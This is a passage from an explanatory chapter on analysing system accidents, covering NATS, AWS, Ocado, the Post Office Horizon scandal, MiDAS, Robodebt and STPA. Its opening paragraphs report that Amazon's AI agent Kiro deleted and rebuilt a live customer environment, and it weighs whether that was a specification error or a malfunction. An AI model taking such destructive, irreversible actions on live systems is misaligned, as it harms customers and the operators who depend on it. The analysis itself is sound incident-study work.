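Both accounts can be right about the facts. The misconfigured role was a configuration fault that explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon's comparison with other tools is weak because an ordinary tool with the same access would have deleted the environment only if a person had commanded or scripted the deletion.

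Kiro may have chosen to rebuild the environment because its instructions didn't mention that customers depended on it. Rebuilding from scratch is a normal way to repair an environment that nobody is using, so this would be a specification error. Kiro may also have mistaken the live environment for a test copy, which would be closer to a malfunction. Concluding that it showed goal-directed behaviour of the kind in the invented city would require some sign that it met an obstacle and got around it, and none of the published accounts describes one.

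Amazon could narrow this down by replaying the task on a copy with the original instructions, then again with an added sentence saying that customers were using the service. It has not published any such test. It introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, but that would help whichever explanation is correct, so we can't infer from it what Amazon found.

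## Finding the cause when every part worked as designed

Flight-plan processing stopped across UK airspace on 28 August 2023. Nine days later, NATS announced that it had confirmed the root cause and put in a fix to prevent a recurrence. It attributed the failure to a rare flight plan that the software could not process. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) then set up an independent panel, which learned that the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, had left out a step that NATS had described in a design document. In July 2024, NATS reported that the 2018 version of the software had contained a separate check that would have passed the plan to a person, and that the supplier's 2021 rewrite did not include it.

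All three explanations are true, and others could be added. NATS lists six features that the flight plan needed to trigger the failure, such as two waypoints with the same name on either side of UK airspace, and says the software would have coped if any one had been missing. The outage probably also wouldn't have happened if either piece of code had been restored or if the backup had run different software. At least nine conditions could therefore equally be called the cause.

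A search for the root cause picks one of several contributing causes. The choice is easy when one part has departed from its specification, but investigators of an interaction failure have no such guide. In the invented city, changing either the 90-second timer or the coordinator that kept clearing it would have released the cars. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, calls the habit of looking for a single cause "root cause seduction". Believing in a single cause gives people an illusion of control. They usually settle on an operator's mistake or a technical failure, fix that, and have the same accident again.

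### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce harmful combinations of events however carefully people run them. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. He had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small failures interacted and the operators could not tell from their instruments what was happening. Two properties make a system prone to such accidents: complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in.

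The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. NATS runs about 270 systems, which form about 36,000 possible pairs and more than three million possible groups of three. Most of these never exchange data, but engineers can't always say in advance which ones matter.

Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem, because complex interactions and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organisation. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when interactions are complex, but tight coupling leaves them time only to follow central instructions exactly. Adding safety devices doesn't resolve this conflict, because each device adds new interactions. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but keep and improve other systems, such as air traffic control.

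Perrow's theory is hard to test, because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and an analyst who already knows about an accident will find plenty of both. A fair test would have people score many systems beforehand and then count accidents over the same amount of use, which takes decades when accidents are rare. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, made this criticism in 1999 and added that the theory fits few real disasters. Many have more ordinary explanations. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) points out that organisations have often ignored warning signs or failed to learn from the past. Perrow largely accepted this, and did not count the Bhopal gas leak as a normal accident. But a manager who did too little testing can still use the theory to claim that an accident was inevitable.

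A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, gave a more constructive reply in the 1980s. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, among them US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and a nuclear power plant. These "high-reliability organisations" seemed able to combine the two styles that Perrow thought incompatible. On a carrier, the crew follows formal rank in quiet periods, but a junior sailor who sees something wrong during a landing can stop it. Crews also rehearse constantly and report their own mistakes.

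However, the researchers picked organisations with good safety records, so they could have missed others that behaved the same way and had a disaster. The political scientist Scott Sagan went through the records of the US nuclear weapons command, which also had a good reputation, and in 1993 described a series of near-disasters that fitted Perrow's theory better.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A system can be dangerous even when all its parts are reliable, and a part that often fails can be harmless if it stops safely. The flight-plan software had run for almost five years without causing a delay, so anyone studying its reliability would have found little to worry about.

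### How CAST works

Leveson's method for analysing accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of events. A controller is any person, organisation or program that gives commands to something and receives feedback about it. Every controller acts on a picture of what it controls, and a sensible command can do harm if that picture is wrong. For example, a driver who wrongly believes the car is in reverse will press the accelerator to back away from a wall and hit it instead.

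The analysis has five steps:

1. Gather the facts. State the loss, the hazard that led to it and the limits that should have prevented it. Set out the events in order, without blame, and turn every surprising event into a question.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what controls what, by which commands, and with what feedback.
3. Ask of each controller why its action, or its failure to act, seemed right at the time.
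4. Find the systemic factors, such as poor communication, cost pressure or gradual change, that affected several controllers at once.
5. Write recommendations, give each an owner, and check later whether they worked.

The third step is to guard against hindsight. Once investigators know the answer, every clue that pointed to it looks obvious. Investigators who guard against this try to explain an operator's mistake, whereas a search for the root cause would often stop there.

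### The UK air traffic failure, step by step

The review panel collected enough information for a CAST analysis, though it did not present its work as one. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 had delays of over three hours and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for airlines, which it estimated from figures supplied by the worst-affected carriers.

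The flight plan, for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, complied fully with international rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added extra waypoints as usual, including Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The airline's original plan already included Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The software confused the two, so the aircraft appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. Within 20 seconds of receiving the plan at 08:32, both the primary system and the backup had stopped. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software normally handled 700 to 800 at busy times.

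The control structure has these main parts:

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | NATS, through safety approvals, audits and price controls | Notices of planned changes, delay figures |
| NATS managers | Staff, through rosters and escalation procedures | Reports from duty managers |
| Frequentis Comsoft | The design of the software and the message switch | NATS's requirements, test results, calls for help |
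| Operations supervisors | Traffic levels, through Eurocontrol's departure limits | Engineers' reports, the rate of manual entry |
| Engineers | The software, through restarts and settings | Alarms and logs |
| Switch operator | The queues in the message switch | Queue alarms |
| Message switch | The flow of plans to the software | An acknowledgement of each plan |
| Flight-plan software | The plans that reach air traffic controllers | Incoming plans |

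Some feedback was missing that day. The log showed engineers that the software had stopped but not which plan had stopped it, and the software sent the switch no acknowledgement while it was in maintenance mode. No one person was in charge of the whole incident.

At the lowest level of the structure, the software treated an impossible route as corrupt data and stopped, because false data on a controller's screen is dangerous. NATS told the panel that the program could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. The panel still thought the program should have set the plan aside. The backup, meant for hardware failures, ran the same code, so it processed the same plan and stopped too.

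The message switch keeps a plan at the front of its queue until the software acknowledges it, which is sensible because later messages may amend earlier ones and none can be lost. But each time engineers restarted the software and it reconnected to the switch, the switch sent the same plan again and the software stopped again. The switch was not designed to discard a message after repeated failures. Both products worked as designed, but together they turned a failure on one plan into an outage of nearly six hours.

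The switch operator had followed procedure and set up a pause queue, which holds back new messages, but the flight plan causing the trouble was already in a different queue. According to NATS, staff believed that the pause queue had stopped the switch from sending anything, so they ruled out a single flight plan as the cause and looked for a more complex fault inside the software. That was a reasonable place to look given what they believed. A simple test might have cast doubt on that belief. Staff could have disconnected the switch, started the software and then reconnected the switch. If the software stopped only on reconnection, something was still getting through.

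The engineers also followed their escalation procedure, from generalists on site to a specialist on call, then to a design expert and finally to the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, which made both products. The specialist joined remotely at 09:06. At 10:12 he and the duty manager agreed that he should drive in to do a full restart, and he arrived at 11:47 after a slow journey. The design expert joined at 11:53 and the supplier at 12:39. Nineteen minutes later the supplier told the switch operator how to isolate the plan. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, so about 70 per cent of the outage had passed before anyone called the supplier. If they had called at nine o'clock, the supplier might not have found the answer as quickly, because it said the engineers' earlier work had let it rule out several causes quickly.

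NATS had four hours of flight plans stored when processing stopped. This gave staff time but also made the problem look less urgent. Some staff thought traffic limits could wait until near the end of the four hours, but those in the operations room knew that stored plans go out of date as flights change. The first limits took effect at 11:00. One group of regional airports learned of the failure from BBC News.

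The CAA chose not to audit changes to this software because a failure seemed unlikely to endanger anyone. It was right about that, since nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the outage. But the CAA did not ordinarily treat lost capacity as a deciding factor when choosing what to audit.

Whether every part worked as designed depends on which document counts as the design. Both products ran as programmed, but the program lacked the step in NATS's design guide, and that omission would count as a fault under the five kinds of cause. But NATS says the steps in the guide were "not fully formalised as requirements", so the supplier could claim to have met its specification. The endless resending was more clearly an interaction failure, and it is the main reason the shutdown, which took seconds, lasted until the afternoon.

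The fourth step is to look for what these controllers had in common. NATS's engineers understood the switch and the software separately, but only the supplier fully understood how they worked together. NATS scheduled its engineers around planned maintenance rather than air traffic, so specialists were at home on a busy bank holiday. The software had changed since 2018, and its replacement, once due in 2015, had been delayed to 2030. The financial incentive to prevent delays was also small, as NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its delay targets, roughly 2 per cent of the outage's total cost.

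The panel made 34 recommendations, and the costs show why the fifth step needs the third. NATS estimated that enough extra staff to enter plans by hand at 80 per cent of normal capacity would cost £10.75 million a year. With each outage costing £75 million to £100 million, the extra staff would pay for themselves only if such outages happened more often than once every seven to nine years, and entering more plans by hand would cause more errors. The panel agreed that it was not worth doing, but asked NATS to reconsider having specialists on site in busy periods. An on-site specialist would have saved about an hour and a half of travel, but his full restart would still have failed because the plan that triggered the outage was still in the queue. A rule to call the supplier after an hour would cost far less and might have saved more time.

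The technical fixes range from narrow to general. NATS first installed a filter against this combination of features, then corrected the code. The panel wanted the system to set aside any plan that would stop it, whatever the reason. The CAA has said it will work with NATS so that processing continues even after errors that nobody has specified.

### Two programs updating the same addresses

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 also came from fixed rules, and the sequence of events that the company published shows no sign of AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how a database called DynamoDB lost its address in the company's Northern Virginia region. Programs find one another through DNS, the internet's address directory. A program called the Planner regularly writes new address plans, and another program, the Enactor, puts them into the directory. Three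 independent copies of the Enactor run so that the work continues if one fails.

An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in use. On the night of the outage, one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere. The slow Enactor then reached the database's main address and wrote its old plan over the new one. At that moment the second Enactor was cleaning up plans much older than its own, and it deleted the old plan that had just gone live. This emptied the database's address record and left every Enactor unable to apply another update, so people had to repair it by hand.

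Checking a plan's age before starting to apply it is a reasonable rule, and so is deleting old plans. The two rules conflict only if one Enactor is slow enough for its check to go out of date. If each Enactor counts as a part, this was an interaction failure between two copies of the same program. AWS treats the whole address system as the part and describes a latent defect in it. The repair is much the same either way. Each Enactor should check the plan's age at the moment of writing and never delete a plan in use.

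That cause accounts for only about a fifth of the outage. Customers could reach the database again by 2:40 am Pacific Time, under three hours after the outage began, but the disruption lasted until 2:20 pm. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, uses the database to renew short leases on its physical machines. Many leases had lapsed by the time the database returned, and the lease managers tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the lease managers.

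New virtual servers then started before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks misclassified them as faulty and removed them from service, restored them when a later check succeeded, and removed them again. The load from this switching slowed the checks and triggered larger automatic removals, until engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 am.

This outage is close to the kind of accident Perrow had in mind. The spare Enactor, the repeated attempts and the health checks were all meant to keep the service running, but each helped stop it or delay its return. The outage is weaker support for his claim that such accidents are inevitable, because AWS could list specific changes. These include a cap on how much capacity the health checks can remove, tests of the lease manager's recovery, and limits on incoming work when queues grow long. AWS also switched off the Planner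 and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the clash.

### A collision in a warehouse

In July 2021 a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where a central computer directs robots that fetch crates from a raised grid. Ocado said that three robots had collided and that the fire had damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid. Ocado did not blame AI. In 2019 a fire had destroyed the company's warehouse in Andover, and investigators traced it to an electrical fault at a robot's charging unit.

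Searching for a root cause gives unrelated answers for the two fires, and repairing the charging unit behind one could not have prevented the collision behind the other. An analyst using CAST would start from the hazard the fires share, a burning robot among many others on a crowded grid. The analyst would then ask what positions the central computer had for the three robots when it sent them towards one another, which part of a robot can catch fire on impact, and how quickly the staff and the sprinklers responded. If nobody had specified what a robot must withstand in a collision, all three could have met their specifications and still burned.

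### Where to stop, and who draws the boundary

Investigators can always look for a further cause, so they have to decide when to stop. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen observed that they tend to stop when they reach a familiar cause that they already know how to fix. This habit favours the kinds of problems they are used to repairing. A better rule is to continue as long as the next answer could change a recommendation and someone they can reach could act on it, and to list the questions left open.

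By that rule, the UK analysis is incomplete. Investigators also need to know why the 2021 rewrite lacked a useful check, because the reason matters for the next rewrite. The supplier may not have known what the check was for, or it may have removed the check on purpose. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel also noted that a report on an earlier NATS outage, in December 2014, had criticised the lack of planning for major incidents. Before recommending more joint rehearsals, investigators should ask what was done about that criticism. On the other hand, over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, and renaming them all would take many countries a long time, while NATS can make its own software handle duplicates much sooner.

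CAST has no fixed stopping point, and it shares a weakness with Perrow's theory. Anyone looking back at an accident can find some missing feedback. An analyst should therefore show that the feedback would have changed what somebody did, as knowing which plan was troublesome surely would have.

The choice of boundary also determines who appears in the analysis, and the party that draws it has an interest in the result. In November 2024, the Civil Aviation Authority published NATS's own investigation and the panel's report on the same day. NATS found that it was effectively impossible to keep an up-to-date map of how all its systems connect. It graded this finding as minor, while the panel called it major. NATS reserves "major" for factors whose absence would have made the incident less likely, and by that definition the missing map is minor because it only prolonged the outage. But NATS graded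 the late call to the supplier as major, even though that also only prolonged the outage.

NATS and the panel also disagreed over the missing code. NATS recommended only that it keep applying its existing design process, and said that checking a supplier's code was not its job. The panel agreed about checking code but wanted NATS to review how it satisfies itself that suppliers test enough. If investigators look only at the supplier, the omission is the supplier's mistake. If they include the buyer, they must also consider the acceptance tests that missed it.

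Although the CAA appointed the panel, the panel called the regulator's resources for overseeing NATS limited. But a full review of how the CAA oversees NATS's investment was outside the panel's scope. The panel also could not measure how common poor treatment by airlines had been, because airlines refused to help it survey their passengers. One airline suggested that such research was a distraction. AWS set the scope of its own account, without an outside panel. It wrote frankly about its programs but gave no figure for what customers lost.

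The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) notes that international regulators want more rigorous analyses that uncover underlying causes. To support such analysis, a report should at least state who set its scope and which controllers it excludes, so that an excluded supplier, regulator or customer can object before the recommendations are final.

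## When a public service's computer errors are blamed on people

When a public service's software gets a sum of money wrong, whoever handled or received the money can look dishonest. The British Post Office, Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare authorities each accused thousands of people because of such errors. As far as the published record shows, all three systems followed fixed rules and none used AI.

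At Maroochy Shire, engineers mistook a man's sabotage for a faulty installation. These organisations made the opposite mistake by blaming people for computer errors, and the people they accused suffered as a result.

### How Horizon created a shortfall

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters run most branches. The software calculates how much cash a branch should hold, the subpostmaster counts the cash, and any missing amount is a shortfall. Worden and Emery note in *Foundation Report* that subpostmasters typically had to make up shortfalls themselves, so the Post Office needed to be confident that it was not charging them for losses they had not caused. Worden was the Post Office's own expert witness.

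One well-documented error came to light in October 2015 through a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland. She was recording the delivery of £8,000 in cash to a small outreach branch. The confirmation screen should have closed when she pressed Enter, but it stayed open, and each further press recorded the delivery again. Horizon ended up with four deliveries, totalling £32,000. If the branch already held £1,000 (an invented figure), Horizon would show £33,000 while the subpostmistress could count only £9,000, a shortfall of £24,000 even though no money was missing.

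The branch's accounts alone showed four deliveries under her name and £24,000 missing. But the sending branch had recorded a single delivery of £8,000, so anyone who compared the two records could find the mistake. Fujitsu then searched for similar cases and found 112 duplicate deliveries at 88 branches since 2010. The Post Office or the branches had already corrected 108 of them. Most victims of this bug therefore got their money back, but only because a second record existed, and many other errors left no such record.

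The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 problems in Horizon, including the one from Dalmellington. The list is part of Mr Justice Fraser's judgment in a case that about 555 claimants brought against the Post Office. At least five of the problems did not affect branch accounts. One entry covers faults that engineers introduced while fixing earlier ones.

### Why operators could not clear themselves

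A branch could look up its own transactions for only about two months. Fujitsu held the complete audit records and the log of known errors. The Post Office had to request audit records from Fujitsu, which charged for requests above a yearly quota. A subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall therefore depended on the Post Office, the organisation making the accusation, to obtain the evidence.

Fujitsu sometimes knew more about a branch's losses than the branch did. A 2010 bug removed discrepancies from branches' screens but left them in the Post Office's central accounts, so operators believed their books balanced. The two sides' computer experts agree in *Second joint statement of Jason Coyne and Dr Robert Worden* that the bug affected about 60 branch accounts. They also note that Fujitsu could identify the branches and the amounts even when no subpostmaster had reported a problem.

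Horizon's errors also led some honest operators to do things that looked dishonest. At the end of each accounting period, an operator had to accept the figures before the branch could carry on trading. The operator could pay any shortfall or ask to settle it later, but the Post Office treated that request as admitting a debt. Some operators who could not pay recorded cash they did not have. This is false accounting, and prosecutors took it as a sign that the operator was hiding a theft. But an operator who could not cover a phantom shortfall had much the same reason to make a false entry as a thief did, so the entry was weak evidence of theft.

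### Remote access

For years the Post Office maintained that nobody outside a branch could alter that branch's accounts, but during the litigation it had to concede that Fujitsu could. Fraser found that Fujitsu's support staff had been able to insert, change or delete transactions in the original version of Horizon without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Some of the insertions would look as though someone in the branch had made them.

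Staff at both companies had recognized this problem. Notes from a meeting about the 2010 bug list several possible repairs, including having Fujitsu write a new figure into the branch's account. According to the notes, this could raise questions about tampering, and news of the bug could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures.

Fujitsu's remote access undermined an inference the prosecutions relied on, that any transaction under a subpostmaster's user name must have been made by the subpostmaster. An investigator would need a complete record of what support staff had done to restore that inference, but until 2015 the logs for Fujitsu's most powerful accounts recorded when staff logged on and off, not what they changed. Remote access does not show that anyone at Fujitsu stole money or meant to create a loss. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer who spoke out,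 described changes intended to repair damaged data.

### The convictions and the public inquiry

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. Rowe gives a figure of more than 700 in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. The lower figure usually refers to cases that the Post Office itself prosecuted in England and Wales, while public prosecutors brought the rest.

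The Inquiry also counts 50 to 60 people who were charged but not convicted, which would be 5 or 6 per cent of the total. Elsewhere it suggests about 7.5 per cent, which would be roughly 80 people. It says its count may be incomplete.

Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting because their lawyers would have told them that a theft conviction probably meant immediate prison. Each guilty plea then looked like further proof that Horizon was accurate.

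Thousands of people who were never charged also lost contracts, savings or homes. The Post Office told the Inquiry of 13 people whose families attribute their suicides to Horizon. The Inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, could not make a definite finding about the cause of all these deaths but regards the connection as a real possibility. By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

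The courts were slow to overturn the convictions. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them and found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. Parliament quashed most of the others by statute in May 2024, and Scotland passed its own law.

So far the Inquiry has published one volume, on the human cost and compensation. In it, Williams finds that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false gains and losses. He also finds that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew this or should have known it. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Williams leaves the supporting evidence and his doubts about the current version's reliability to later volumes.

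The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry plans to publish those volumes together, after the people it criticises have had a chance to respond. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal, 2026) reports that the letters warning them of the criticism delayed publication until September at the earliest. At the end of November the report had still not appeared. By then, Rowe reports, police were concentrating on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution.

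### The presumption that a computer works

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the history. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the machine was working properly, or that any defect had not affected the document's accuracy. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and since 2000 the presumption has applied instead. If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked.

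The argument for the presumption is mostly practical. Computers produce some of the evidence in a large share of prosecutions, including routine driving cases. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the ministry's warning that requiring proof for every device could slow cases down. Most devices work, and a defendant who gives no reason to doubt a speed camera should not be able to halt a trial by asking for its engineering records.

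The Law Commission also relied on a claim that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data, but the Dalmellington error was neither. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Commission's conclusions were wrong and calls for urgent reform.

A defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence, and in the Horizon cases the prosecutor and its supplier held that evidence. A court could also correctly believe that Horizon almost always worked and still convict the wrong person, because software that is right nearly every time can be wrong in most of the cases that reach court. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts monthly and the software gets 99.9 per cent of the balances right. If every error creates a shortfall, there will be 144 false shortfalls a year. If operators steal from 50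 branches that year, about three-quarters of all the shortfalls (144 of 194) will be false.

Bringing back section 69 might not have prevented this. Long after its repeal, Fujitsu employees kept signing witness statements with a standard paragraph saying the computer had been operating properly. A court that asked for a certificate would probably have got the same paragraph. The defence needed the error logs and someone qualified to read them.

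The ministry took evidence on reform from January to April 2025, and in 2026 it still promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". Its proposed reform would cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, and exclude what a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The ministry also excludes breathalyser readouts, which is odd because a breathalyser calculates its result.

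The Post Office cases depended on whether the software was working properly. That question is less useful for a system that outputs probabilities, because a detector designed to be right nine times out of ten can be working properly and still give a wrong result. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university project on such systems in criminal justice, responded to the ministry. A rule suited to these detectors would require the prosecution to disclose the error rate, even when the detector was working properly.

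### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, a program called MiDAS decided whether people in Michigan had claimed unemployment benefit fraudulently. When its records conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the program could find that the claim was fraudulent. The claimant then owed the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so a $1,000 overpayment could become a $5,000 debt before interest.

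Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases in this period. The widely quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an early review of some of these cases. Reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases they examined, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

The full review gave a somewhat lower figure. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. The totals in the last column are calculated from its percentages.

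| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

If the program decided every case in the early batch alone, then about 74 per cent of the remaining findings it made alone were wrong, and the early batch's 93 per cent would overstate the error rate for the whole period. By the agency's count, these cases and another 4,955 that had gone to appeal involved 49,910 people. There were fewer people than cases because some people had more than one.

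Claimants whose cases were reversed had not always been entitled to the money. The agency says that in most of these cases it had paid too much, but the claimant had not intended fraud. The findings of Michigan's program were much better evidence of an overpayment than of a lie. To establish a lie, somebody had to find out what the claimant knew, and the agency could not learn that from a missing reply to an unread message.

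Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS also often lacked information it needed for a decision because of a failure in importing data. That was a fault, whereas treating silence as fraud was a specification error, because the program did what people had programmed it to do.

### Why a good detector can make mostly false accusations

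When dishonesty is rare, most of the people a detector flags can be honest, even if its data is clean. Suppose a service has 10,000 claimants, of whom 1 per cent are dishonest. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the dishonest claimants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones, so it flags 90 dishonest claimants and 495 honest ones.

- Of the 100 dishonest claimants, the detector flags 90.
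- Of the 9,900 honest claimants, it flags 495.

The system has made 585 accusations, of which 495, or about 85 per cent, are wrong. Prior odds matter here in the same way as they do when deciding between an attack and a fault. The match with Michigan's 85 per cent is a coincidence, since nobody has published the rates at which MiDAS caught fraud and flagged honest people.

Only 15 per cent of this detector's accusations are correct, and that is the figure that matters to an accused person. An official might still advertise the detector as 95 per cent accurate, because about 95 per cent of all 10,000 decisions are correct. Raising the catch rate from 90 to 100 per cent would hardly help, because it would add ten correct accusations and leave the 495 false ones. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would reduce the false accusations to about 50, or 35 per cent of all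 accusations.

### Robodebt and averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme worked as intended. Welfare payments there depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office holds income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. From 2015 the government compared its welfare records with the tax records. If a recipient did not explain a difference, the software spread the income in the tax record evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

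In a simplified example with invented benefit rules, a woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly reports no income and receives A$600 a fortnight. Then she finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150, so the software calculates that she was overpaid (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = A$425 in each fortnight she claimed. It gives her a debt of A$5,525 for the 13 fortnights, although she was entitled to all the money she received.

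Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It tends to fail for people with casual or seasonal work, who are also likely to need benefits between jobs. MiDAS made a similar error with wages that Michigan employers reported by the quarter. The agency later discovered that people had not earned those wages in the weeks for which they claimed benefits.

Recipients could rebut the Australian debts with payslips, sometimes from several years earlier. Deanna Amato, who challenged hers in the Federal Court, had received a demand for about A$2,750. When officials checked her actual pay, they found she owed A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that income averaging alone could not establish her debt. A later Federal Court judgment found that the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people on the basis of income averaging.

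Software testing would not have exposed the problem, because the program calculated the averages correctly. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in writing in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. The error was in the software's specification, and people caused it by deciding to use averaging despite this advice.

### Checks before an accusation

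Error logs are most useful to an accused person when the software is faulty. The organisation should hand over the known errors, the record of remote changes and the full transaction history as soon as it accuses someone, without waiting for them to name a particular bug. (Claims against a product's maker have separate disclosure rules.) Error logs would not have shown the mistake in Robodebt, so the organisation should also disclose the calculation and the legal authority for it. An Australian who saw "annual income ÷ 26" beside her payslips could have found the mistake herself.

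Someone must also have the power to overturn the program's output. In 2015 Michigan began to require employees to review and issue fraud findings, according to a Guardian report archived by the AI Incident Database. The review of the older cases suggests that employee involvement is not enough, because 44 per cent of the findings that an investigator had handled were still wrong. Investigators may have received harder cases, so comparing this figure with the 85 per cent error rate for cases the program decided alone cannot show how much they helped.

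A reviewer adds little by reading the same wrong figures. In the invented example above, a reviewer who only confirms that the screen shows a discrepancy will uphold all 585 accusations. Suppose instead that the reviewer gathers fresh evidence, upholds 90 per cent of the correct accusations and clears 90 per cent of the honest people accused. About 81 correct accusations and 50 false ones remain, so the share that are wrong falls from 85 per cent to 38 per cent. That is still far too high for a penalty, let alone a prison sentence.

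A sudden rise in accusations should make an organisation suspect its own system. If a service normally finds four serious shortfalls a month, chance alone would produce twelve or more in about one month in 1,100. When such a month follows a software change, the organisation should investigate the change before it suspects a wave of theft among people who had handled money honestly for years. It has to count accusations per case examined, though. Robodebt raised checks from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week, which would have produced many more debt notices even with a correct formula.

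Penalties should wait until someone has confirmed the accusation from an independent source, such as payslips, a bank record or the branch that sent the cash. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) commits the agency to delaying collection while an appeal is pending. This protects only people who appeal, and appeals had resolved 4,955 of the 67,739 fraud cases in the agency's count, or about 7 per cent. Someone therefore has to confirm each accusation even when the accused person doesn't appeal. Waiting costs the public some money, because a few dishonest claimants will spend what they owe or disappear. The Michigan agency collected first and had to refund more than $20.8 million.

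## Testing a system before use and limiting what it can do

Testing software against its specification cannot reveal a mistake in the specification, such as Robodebt's income averaging. Engineers therefore have to analyse what could go wrong, as well as run tests, before a system goes live. They also need to limit what the running system can do, because analysis and tests will not catch everything.

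### Hazard analysis with STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the same diagrams of controllers, commands and feedback as CAST, Nancy Leveson's method for analysing accidents, but engineers apply it to a design before anything has gone wrong. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the work into four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
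2. Model the control structure.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning commands (or missing commands) that would lead to a hazard in some situation.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about.

In the invented city, a signal controller runs the junction where a side street meets a busy main road. The losses are deaths, injuries and long delays. One hazard is that cars from both roads enter the junction at once. Another is that a driver waits with no prospect of a green light and eventually drives through the red. In the control structure, the city's engineers set limits, a regional coordinator sends timing plans, the junction controller switches the lights, and a camera reports who is waiting.

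For the third step, the engineers take each command and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Two of the answers for "turn the side street green" might be:

| Problem | Unsafe control action | Constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | The controller turns the side street green while cars from the main road are still crossing | Every direction must show red for three seconds before the side street gets a green |
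| Left out | The controller keeps the side street red after somebody has waited two minutes | The side street must get a green within two minutes of anyone's arrival, whatever the timing plan contains |

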